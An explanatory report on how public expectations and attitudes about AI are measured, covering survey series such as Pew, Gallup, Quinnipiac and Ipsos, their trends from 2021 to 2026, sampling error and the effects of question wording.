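# How public expectations about AI are measured, and what effect they have had

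## What counts as a public expectation about AI

Public expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) are the beliefs that people outside the AI industry hold about what the technology will do and what its consequences will be, such as whether it will take jobs, diagnose disease, drive cars or escape human control. Academic interest in the subject grew quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Pollsters ask the public the same questions year after year, and some researchers ask for numerical forecasts. Others study material such as newspaper articles, social media posts, search engine queries, novels and films.

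Some of these materials do not measure expectations at all. An expectation, strictly, is a belief about what will happen. In its complete form it has an outcome, a probability and a date, such as "there is a 60% chance that AI will halve the number of bookkeepers by 2040". Few people hold beliefs this specific, and few surveys ask for them. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults whether AI would lead to fewer jobs, more jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. That question still measures an expectation, although the answers have an outcome and a date but no probability. "Are you worried about AI?" does not measure one, because people can answer it without saying what they think will happen.

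### Expectation, attitude, salience and frame

A bookkeeper can worry about AI, read about it every day and search for it often, while thinking that it will never take her job. She may be worried about surveillance, her children's schooling or other people's jobs.

The bookkeeper's worry is an attitude. She evaluates AI unfavourably, but she may have no belief about the future. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a typical attitude question, which asked respondents whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). A risk is something that might happen, so the question touches on the future, but it names no outcome or date. If the bookkeeper answered 6, nobody could tell from her answer what she expects to happen.

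What people expect AI to do can differ from what they think would be good, and the best evidence for this comes from Germany. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade and gave each of 1,100 participants a random 15 of them. Participants rated each statement on several six-point scales, including one from "will not happen" to "will happen" and another from positive to negative. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between the average ratings on these two scales was 0.054, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Participants rated misuse of AI by criminals the second most likely of all the statements, and the most negative. Perceived risks and benefits together accounted for about 96% of the variation in how good or bad the statements seemed.

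Seventy-one averages are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and the study covers one country. But among individual participants too, those who expected more of the projections to come true did not judge them more or less favourably overall. A fall in AI's popularity is therefore poor evidence that people have changed their minds about what AI will do.

Questions about worry over one's own job fall between the two. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. That figure may include both workers who think the loss is likely and workers who think it is improbable but would be ruinous.

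The bookkeeper's reading and searching are signs of salience, which is the amount of attention a subject receives regardless of what people think of it. Alarm raises salience, but so do curiosity, homework and product launches.

Finally, a frame is the angle from which a text presents its subject, such as AI as economic progress or AI as a danger. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the frames in newspaper articles, posts on Twitter (now X) and interviews with AI professionals. They repeat an observation from earlier sociology that framing belongs to public culture "while interpretation is private". The bookkeeper may read three hundred articles a year that present AI as a threat to office work and still believe that her clients will want a person. Counting those articles is a useful way to measure her exposure to the frame, but it does not show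 how she interpreted it.

### One society, four instruments

Suppose everyone in a country thought and behaved as she does. A pollster would find nearly everyone concerned about AI, but almost nobody who expected it to take their own job. Both results would be correct, even though they could produce opposite headlines. American polls show a milder version of this split. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. In the same poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*.

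The country's news archive would hold many articles about AI, since readers like the bookkeeper keep turning to them. The number of articles would show how much attention editors gave the subject, and their framing would show how reporters and the people they quoted chose to present it. The almost universal belief that one's own job is safe might not appear in the archive at all, because people expecting to keep their jobs is not news.

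A search index measures how often people look up a term. A search for "will AI replace bookkeepers" counts the same whether the person typing is frightened by the idea or finds it silly, so the index could be as high in a country where nobody expects to lose their job to AI as in one where everybody does.

A corpus of the country's novels and films, collected by researchers according to stated rules, would show which futures a fairly small number of writers thought worth a story. Because stories need conflict, many could feature rebellious machines even if readers expect no rebellion. Still, they may well reveal which futures people find easy to picture, which a survey with fixed answers can miss.

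### Why expectations might matter: two theories

Much of the scholarship on expectations is unrelated to polling and comes from sociologists of science, who noticed that statements about the future affect the present. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed such statements through a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements.

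*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes this process as a cycle. It starts with a vague picture of a possible world. People who take the picture seriously translate it into specific functions the technology must perform. Those functions then define a project, with funding and a protected space for researchers, and the work leads to another round of promises and requirements. After several rounds the gap between the promise and the technology may shrink, though not always. The central idea of what scholars call the sociology of expectations is that promises attract money and effort, and so help bring about what they describe.

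The theory does not hold that promising something is enough to make it happen. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) urged scholars to study how people use claims about the future instead of trying to predict it. The same paper dwells on the many promised futures that never arrived. Its main case is the transplanting of animal organs into people, a field whose prospects had changed markedly over time. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations gain strength, collapse, can no longer coordinate people, and sometimes return in a changed form.

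*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes such a cycle in AI investment. In its account, expected productivity supports company valuations and the building of infrastructure, firms may then automate more to justify what they have spent, and financial exposure accumulates if the returns come late. The paper proposes this as theory and does not measure it, and the expectations it describes belong largely to investors and firms rather than the public.

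The word "expectation" can mean a belief about the future or a public statement about it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, defined expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". A representation is something people present to others. A chief executive can issue one without believing it, and investors can act on it while most of the population has never heard of it. Van Lente's word "promise" suits this public statement better and leaves "expectation" for the belief. The sociologists give good reasons to think that promises influence where money goes. Whether the beliefs of people such as bookkeepers have any effect is a separate question, and Borup and Konrad note that in some fields certain groups produce the expectations while others follow them more or less passively.

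The other body of theory works on a larger scale. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009, at first to explain how national projects in science and technology fit a nation's idea of itself. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, quotes Jasanoff's later definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people understand to be attainable through science and technology. This definition excludes a vision that only one engineer holds and a popular vision that no institution backs. It also excludes the bookkeeper's worry, because an imaginary concerns a future that people want.

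Hendriks and colleagues distinguish the two theories by purpose. The promises that sociologists of expectations study serve immediate goals, such as winning funds for a particular innovation, whereas an imaginary is the wider vision within which such promises gain or lose support. Their example is Industry 4.0, a programme for digitising German manufacturing. Companies promised smoother processes and new business models, and they made these promises within a collective vision of Germany's industrial future.

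In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applies both theories to essays by the heads of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, and argues that the specific technical claims in the essays serve partly to make a larger vision credible. Barkett concedes that a close reading of two texts cannot establish how audiences received them. This is a major limitation because the "collectively held" part of the definition remains an assumption without evidence about audiences.

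### Several publics

It is also unclear who "the public" is. The term covers groups that differ by country, age, political party and experience of AI, and a national or global average may not describe any of them.

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples. They sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values, without using their views of AI, and found that favourable judgements of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across profiles. Optimism about science and technology in general predicted a favourable view of AI in every country. Other values were less consistent predictors. Secular reasoning was associated with a better opinion of AI in one profile and, on weaker evidence, with a worse opinion in another, so averaging the two would hide both relationships.

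How views of AI differ by age depends on the question. Older participants in the German study by Brauner and colleagues saw AI as riskier, while Generation Z was the group most likely to expect fewer job opportunities in the Quinnipiac poll, according to eWeek. These findings are compatible because one concerns an evaluation and the other a belief, and they come from different countries and years.

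Party differences also depend on the question. In the poll described in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use, while Republicans were divided. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports concern about the pace of development in both parties. Americans may disagree more about what their government will do than about AI itself.

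YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Daily users and people who have never tried it may picture different things when an interviewer says "AI".

### The vocabulary of measurement

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. A count of newspaper articles about AI may have high construct validity as a measure of editors' attention but very little as a measure of readers' expectations.

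Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Researchers often estimate it from a single sitting by checking whether people answer several questions on one theme consistently. Brauner and colleagues report scores from 0.73 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect consistency, for traits such as openness and readiness to use technology. They used only one question per projection to measure likelihood, so this check cannot apply to those ratings. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as when someone uses a bathroom scale to measure height.

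A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, for instance through a random draw from a list of addresses. This lets statisticians calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth by luck alone, but the calculation does not account for error caused by people refusing to answer.

An opt-in panel is a pool of survey takers who signed themselves up, usually online. Survey companies select or weight the members to resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members may still differ from everyone else in ways that nobody adjusted for, such as how comfortable they are with computers, which could affect their answers about AI.

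In a repeated cross-section, pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 56% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, and in March 2026 it found that 70% did. These figures show a net rise of 14 points, but not how many people changed their minds. Fourteen in every hundred may have come to expect fewer opportunities, or 30 may have done so while 16 moved the other way.

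Researchers can tell those cases apart with a panel study, in which they question the same people repeatedly over time. But some participants drop out, and answering questions about AI every few months may make participants think about it more than other people do.

### Three tests

Three tests help to judge whether a method measures public expectations, and how well.

Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 newspaper articles and almost 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, but they acknowledge that the people who wrote them do not represent the population. Collecting more posts from the same group would describe that group more precisely without making it more representative.

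**Does it record beliefs about the future?** The bookkeeper's worry, reading and searches fail this test, even when measured accurately. A carefully designed questionnaire can measure expectations separately from such things. The survey in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* has separate questions on how much people think they know about AI, whether it does more harm than good, and whether it will reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Only the jobs question measures an expectation.

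**Are its readings comparable over time?** Comparison requires the same question and the same kind of sample or, for texts, the same sources and selection rules. Outsiders can end a series. The Twitter posts that Anthis and colleagues collected stop in April 2023, shortly before the company closed the channel researchers used to obtain them. "AI" must also keep roughly the same meaning, which is harder to ensure. In a British study from 2019 that Brauner and colleagues cite, a quarter of participants associated AI mainly with robots. Someone who hears the same question today may think first of a chatbot, so a change in the answers could reflect a change in what the word brings to mind, even if nobody's opinion of robots has changed.

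## Repeated surveys and the trends they show

Few organisations have asked the public the same questions about AI over a long period, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* Most of the well-documented survey series are American and started after 2020.

### How the series are built

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults much the same question about AI six times since November 2021, roughly once a year. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew swaps the order of the first two answers for some respondents so that the order doesn't favor either one. The respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing pool that Pew recruited by drawing home addresses at random. In June 2026, 3,488 of them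 answered, most of them online. Panelists take many surveys, but Pew's trend tables give only the totals for each date, so the series works as a repeated cross-section.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares Pew's survey with four others that also use probability samples. Gallup runs one of them each year with Bentley University, and 3,270 adults took part in May 2026. Respondents say whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both.

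The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) is the only one of the five that does not use a standing panel. Its interviewers dial randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, and questioned 1,397 adults in March 2026. Its main question is whether, in people's day-to-day lives, AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good". Quinnipiac has no fixed timetable, but asked this in April 2025, in March 2026, and again for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published in September.

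*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports on a newer and smaller survey. The centre questioned 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the survey is a panel study, and it is the only one of these series that reports how individuals changed their answers. Its central question is what impact AI will have on the United States over the next 10 years, with answers ranging from very positive to very negative.

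NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has a randomly recruited panel called AmeriSpeak. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked about 1,100 adults in August 2025, and a similar number in November, whether AI would make American society better or worse over 20 years. NORC also polls with the Associated Press as AP-NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development.

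Outside the United States, the longest series here is the Ipsos AI Monitor, which the polling company Ipsos has run every year since 2022. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, gives the 2025 sample as 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries.

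YouGov polls far more often, using an opt-in panel. For CBS News (2026), it interviewed 2,064 adults in May and weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote. Our World in Data highlights two of its recurring questions, on whether working adults worry about automation of their own jobs and whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. YouGov's weekly polls with *The Economist* also cover AI often, but the questions vary from poll to poll. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society and 16% mostly or entirely positive ones. In May, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because the questions differ, the four-point difference in negative answers does not show a trend.

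The most frequent measurements come from an automated survey run by a sociologist at Stony Brook University. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes the survey, which has recruited 11 new American respondents every day since 18 April 2024. They are drawn from about 90,000 eligible users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each receives 30 cents for about two minutes' work and rates their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale. Jones chose 11 respondents a day because he pays for the survey himself. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

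### Questions about the future and questions about feelings

Of these questions, the ones about jobs come closest to measuring only expectations. Ipsos's statement that AI will profoundly change daily life within three to five years is similar, because people can agree with it whether or not they would welcome the change.

Annenberg, NORC and Quinnipiac ask questions that combine what people expect AI to do with whether they think it would be good or bad. Two people may both expect AI to write most popular songs by 2036, but one would call that a negative impact and the other a positive one. A rise in the share answering "negative" could therefore mean that people expect different effects or that they judge the same effects differently.

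The remaining questions record attitudes rather than expectations, though the two kinds of question can differ only in verb tense. Gallup asks about the harm AI does, and Quinnipiac asks about the harm it will do. In September 2026, Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, but as with worry about one's own job, the answers do not show how likely people think the outcome is.

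| Series | Subject of the question | What it records | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Number of US jobs over 20 years | Expectation | Fewer: 64% (August 2024), 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | Number of US jobs over 10 years | Expectation | Fewer: 75% (2024), 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Job opportunities, no date given | Expectation | Fewer: 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
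| Ipsos | Profound change in daily life within 3–5 years | Expectation | Agree: 66% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over 10 years | Expectation and evaluation | Negative: 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| NORC | Better or worse society over 20 years | Expectation and evaluation | Worse: 51% (August 2025), 54% (November 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Good or harm AI will do in daily life | Expectation and evaluation | More harm: 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
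| Pew Research Center | Excitement or concern | Attitude | More concerned: 37% (2021), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | Good or harm AI does | Attitude | More harm: 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Labow | Pace of AI development | Attitude | Too quickly: 64% (September 2026) |
| Jones | Support for further development, from −3 to +3 | Attitude | +0.99 (spring 2024), +0.46 (May 2026) |

### Pew's trend and the role of chance

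When Pew first asked in 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. That share was 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

Pew's margin of error helps readers judge whether the latest rise, from 50% to 52%, is evidence of growing alarm. For the June 2026 survey, the margin is 1.8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If Pew repeated the survey many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.8 points of the figure it would get from questioning every adult, assuming chance was the only source of error.

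The June 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a survey of the same design would have a margin of about 1.8 × √(3,488 ÷ 5,023), or 1.5 points. The margin for the change between the two surveys is larger than either, but smaller than their sum, because the two errors often partly cancel out:

√(1.8² + 1.5²) = 2.3 points

The rise of 2 points is smaller than this, so chance could explain it. If opinion had not changed, two surveys of these sizes would differ by 2 points or more about 9% of the time. Pew also rounds its results to whole numbers, so the unrounded difference between the two could be anything from 1 to 3 points.

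The 15-point rise since 2021, by contrast, is about six times the margin of error for the change, which is 2.5 points if the 2021 survey had the same margin as the latest one. Chance would be a serious explanation only if Pew had surveyed about 50 people or fewer in 2021.

Of the 15-point change, 14 points came between Pew's December 2022 and August 2023 surveys, during ChatGPT's first months on the market. Both surveys used the same wording, so a new question does not explain the change between them. Pew's 2021 question was different, with a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but its result was almost the same as the one from December 2022. Ipsos also found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 waves, and only small ones since. The timing makes ChatGPT's release an obvious possible cause, but surveys a year apart cannot separate its effect from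 that of other events.

In Pew's August 2024 survey, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% did. The 2024 sample was 5,410 people, according to Stanford HAI, and the margin of error for the change is about 2.3 points, so the 7-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Between the same two surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%, which is not a detectable rise. Perhaps many of those who changed their forecast about jobs were already concerned for other reasons.

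### The downturn since spring 2025

Some other series show larger changes in attitudes. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share expecting fewer jobs within a decade rose by 6 percentage points from 2025 to 2026. Gallup describes this as the end of two years of improving attitudes.

Jones's daily series has a turning point at about the same time. He fitted two straight lines to the daily averages and let the data determine the date of the switch between them. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 points a year. The standard error on that date is 19 days, so the turn could plausibly have come between mid-March and late May, a narrower range than a yearly survey could give.

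Jones calls this analysis speculative, and his averages for the first and last 30 days are less precise than he reports. He gives a margin of about 0.05 points either side. But 30 days of responses cover only about 330 people, and the spread of answers implied by his comparison of men and women would put the margin nearer 0.2. The fall from 0.99 to 0.46 is still clear with the wider margin.

The latest average is also still above zero, which means that the typical respondent slightly supports further development. Earlier surveys found support too. Jones cites one from 2018 in which 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, and in 82 weeks of a similar survey that he ran from 2020, average support never fell below the midpoint. He predicts that the average will reach 0.01 in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027, based on extending the current line, which he concedes is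 perhaps ill-advised.

Quinnipiac's results are consistent with a turn in opinion in spring 2025. When it first asked, in April 2025, 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, 55% did. Most of that rise came from people who had not taken a side. The share giving no answer fell by 7 points, from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4, from 38% to 34%.

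The decline may have slowed in 2026. Quinnipiac's September figure of 53% is little different from March's. The share of Annenberg respondents expecting a negative impact on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5% between the survey's two waves, a change well within the margin of error. The same people became much more opposed to new data centres in their area over those months, so the survey could detect a shift in opinion. Jones's method uses one straight line from April 2025 onwards, so it would not show a slowdown.

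Annenberg's two waves also show how much individual answers can change while the total stays stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Either some respondents became more hopeful and others gloomier, or they answered somewhat carelessly on one occasion. Two waves are too few to tell these explanations apart.

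A single question about AI's overall impact combines beliefs that differ widely by subject. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, covering some of them in each wave. For medical research, 57% of Americans expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For jobs, the figures were 12% and 58%, and for personal privacy, 6% and 69%.

### Young adults and the political parties

Pew's national figure for concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but the trend differed by age. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern among adults under 30 rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

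Results for an age group have wider margins of error because they are based on fewer people. The 8-point rise among under-30s, from 47% in 2025 to 55% in 2026, is still probably real, because even if they made up only a tenth of each sample, the margin of error for the change would be about 7.4 points.

Young people have also become more pessimistic about jobs. The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year. In Jones's survey, too, support fell faster among younger respondents. But the CBS News poll of May 2026 found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses, though most younger people did expect them.

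This seems odd, because young adults use AI more than older adults do, and in the population as a whole, frequent users are more positive about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Part of the explanation may be that people who like AI choose to use it. If so, sceptics who were persuaded or required to use it wouldn't necessarily become optimists, and approval could fall even as use grows.

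Concern about AI used to be more common among Republicans but is now more common among Democrats. In 2021 and 2023, the concerned share was about 15 points higher among Republicans, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, the parties were about equal, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats concerned (Pew Research Center, 2025). In June 2026, the shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Roser's account of Pew's figures. Since the national total was the same as in 2023, these figures imply that Republicans have grown less concerned and Democrats more concerned.

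Confidence in government shifted in the same way. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

Jones first saw average Republican support for AI development overtake Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may view a powerful new technology more favorably when their own party governs. Pew's figures on regulation fit this idea, since supporters of the party in power have become more trusting than their opponents. But Jones also offers other explanations, including Elon Musk's growing association with AI. We cannot tell from these surveys which explanation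 is right, though a future change of government would provide a better test.

AP-NORC found in September 2026 that majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. Among all adults, 64% thought it was too fast, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew's February survey put the share answering "too quickly" at 63%, and Tech Newsday reports that a YouGov poll in May put it at 71%. The partisan gap is similar on how serious the risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

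### Other countries

Americans are unusually wary of AI. Ipsos (2026) found that products and services using AI made 29% of people in North America excited and 65% nervous. The corresponding figures were 64% and 52% in the Asia-Pacific region, 56% and 47% in Latin America, and 39% and 50% in Europe.

Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Britain are nervous about AI and 29% are excited, which makes Britain more like North America than the rest of Europe. Within the European Union, a European Commission survey found that younger, poorer and less educated workers were the most afraid of being displaced at work, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026).

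The Asian figures for excitement and nervousness add up to more than 100% because Ipsos asks about the two separately, and it reports that many people agree with both statements. Asking separately also allows positive and negative views to rise together. Stanford HAI reports that across the countries surveyed, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose from 50% to 52%. Pew's question could miss such a change, because people who became both more excited and more concerned could still answer "equally".

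The joint rise did not continue into 2026. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* put average nervousness at 53% in 2025, and it fell to 50% in 2026. But the 2025 average covers 30 countries and the 2026 average covers 32, so some of that fall may come from the change in countries.

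How much change people expect from AI also varies by country. In 2025, more than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI products to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Southeast Asians were also among the most favourable towards AI, so people can expect great change from AI without disliking it. Fewer people expect to lose their own job to AI. In both 2024 and 2025, 11% of Ipsos's respondents worldwide thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and 56% thought it not likely.

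A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar divide between richer and poorer countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 38% of people in advanced economies believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, while 37% believed the reverse. In emerging economies, half believed the benefits were greater.

Some of this divide could come from who answers. The Melbourne survey reached 48,340 people in 47 countries online, and Stanford HAI notes that its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The researchers report that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education, but that adjustment cannot supply the views of Nigerians who are rarely online.

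## How wording, samples and false respondents change survey results

In one 2026 survey, 9% of Americans took a positive view of AI; in another, 42% did. Both surveys used probability samples. The 42% comes from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026), which reports an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults carried out in October for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. Roser compared five surveys with probability samples to see how much of a difference like this comes from the wording.

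| Survey (2026) | Choice offered | Positive | Middle | Negative | Negative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | 9% | 37% | 52% | 43 points |
| Gallup, May | More good, more harm, or equal amounts | 9% | 52% | 39% | 30 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Positive, equal or negative impact on the US | 18% | 35% | 39% | 21 points |
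| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More good or more harm | 34% | not offered | 55% | 21 points |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | not offered | 57% | 15 points |

More people were negative than positive in all five, but the positive share depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. It is between 9% and 18% when they can, and 34% or 42% when they can't. Pew's figures show more than five negative answers for each positive one and the October poll's show about 1.4, yet both could describe the same population.

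Gallup and Quinnipiac both ask whether AI does more harm or good, but only Gallup lets people answer that it does equal amounts of both. The share choosing harm was 16 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Gallup's, and the share choosing good was 25 points higher. Perhaps people who take the middle answer lean slightly positive when they have to pick a side. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asks about AI's current effects and Quinnipiac asks about its future effects on people's daily lives.

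An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters gives a cleaner comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Asked for their general view of AI, 46% were negative and 26% positive, leaving 28% who were neither. The negative lead was similar on the two questions, at 23 and 20 points.

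Pew's 9% is also easy to misread as the share of Americans who find AI exciting, because Pew asked people to weigh their excitement against their concern. Quinnipiac asked about the two separately, and found that 35% were at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans were both.

Negative answers can lose their lead over positive ones when a poll asks about personal effects or a particular use of AI. In the October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Quinnipiac found people almost evenly divided on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. Roser's conclusion therefore holds for AI in general, but not for every use of AI or for people's own experience of it.

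### Pew's change of question

According to an endnote by Roser, Pew's 2021 question defined AI and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples of what it does. In later waves, Pew dropped the definition and replaced "artificial intelligence computer programs" with "artificial intelligence (AI)". The answer options stayed the same, and Pew publishes all the results as one trend.

Speech recognition is a fairly harmless example of AI, so people who had just read about it in the 2021 definition may have been less worried than people left to think of their own examples. The concerned share was 37% that year and 38% in December 2022, but the new wording could have raised the second figure enough to hide a fall in people's actual concern.

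If the newer wording would have produced 42% in 2021, the true rise by 2026 would be 10 points instead of 15. To measure the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

The later waves are safer to compare because they use the same question. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and June 2026, so leaving out the 2021 figure makes almost no difference to the size of the trend. But it does remove the only survey from before ChatGPT's release.

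A definition of AI gives all respondents roughly the same technology to think about. Quinnipiac still begins with one, and its examples in 2026 were creating text and images and making decisions. But a definition written for the AI of 2021 would now be out of date, and each time a pollster updates the definition, it creates another break in the series.

### Two questions about regulation

Wording can change which side appears to have more support. Stanford HAI reports two surveys about regulation whose results seem to conflict. In an Ipsos survey conducted with Google across several countries, 58% of people gave priority to advancing science, medicine and other fields, and 41% to protecting industries through regulation. In CHIP50, an American survey, 41% expected that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% expected that it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

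The Google survey presents regulation as an alternative to scientific progress, so someone who wants both new medicines and strict rules has to give up one of them. "Protecting industries" is only one purpose of regulation, and a parent who wants rules to protect children may not find their view in either answer. Almost everyone chose one of the two, so the results show little sign of people with these views.

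CHIP50 respondents compare the regulation they expect with the regulation they want. The 41% therefore excludes anyone who expects to get what they want, whether that is strict rules or none. It measures how many people expect to be disappointed, and the share who want strict regulation could be larger or smaller.

The two surveys also cover different populations. In the 19 countries that Stanford HAI lists for the Google survey, the share choosing science ranged from 46% to 71%, so an average across countries is a poor guide to American opinion.

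Google, the sponsor, has an interest in the results because it sells AI products and would have to follow any new rules. Its sponsorship doesn't mean the answers are false, but a sponsor can influence a survey by choosing the question or by publishing only the results it likes. Ipsos also conducted the October poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society, so the choice of polling company does not explain the favourable result.

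Large majorities favor more regulation when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in Annenberg's, 68% said it had done too little. These questions have the opposite weakness to Google's, since people can ask for more regulation without considering what drawbacks it might have. Campaigners on either side of a bill can therefore commission a poll that appears to support them.

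### Opinions that people barely hold

Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much about AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Many people seem to want more regulation without having thought about which level of government should provide it.

Uncertainty also varies by subject and by how much people use AI. When Annenberg asked about AI's impact over the next 10 years, 7% were unsure about jobs, 26% about household utility costs and 30% about competition with China. On its overall impact, 15% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure, compared with 5% of heavy users. If a pollster offers no "not sure" answer, unsure respondents must skip the question or choose an opinion on the spot, which may depend on the wording or on something they saw recently.

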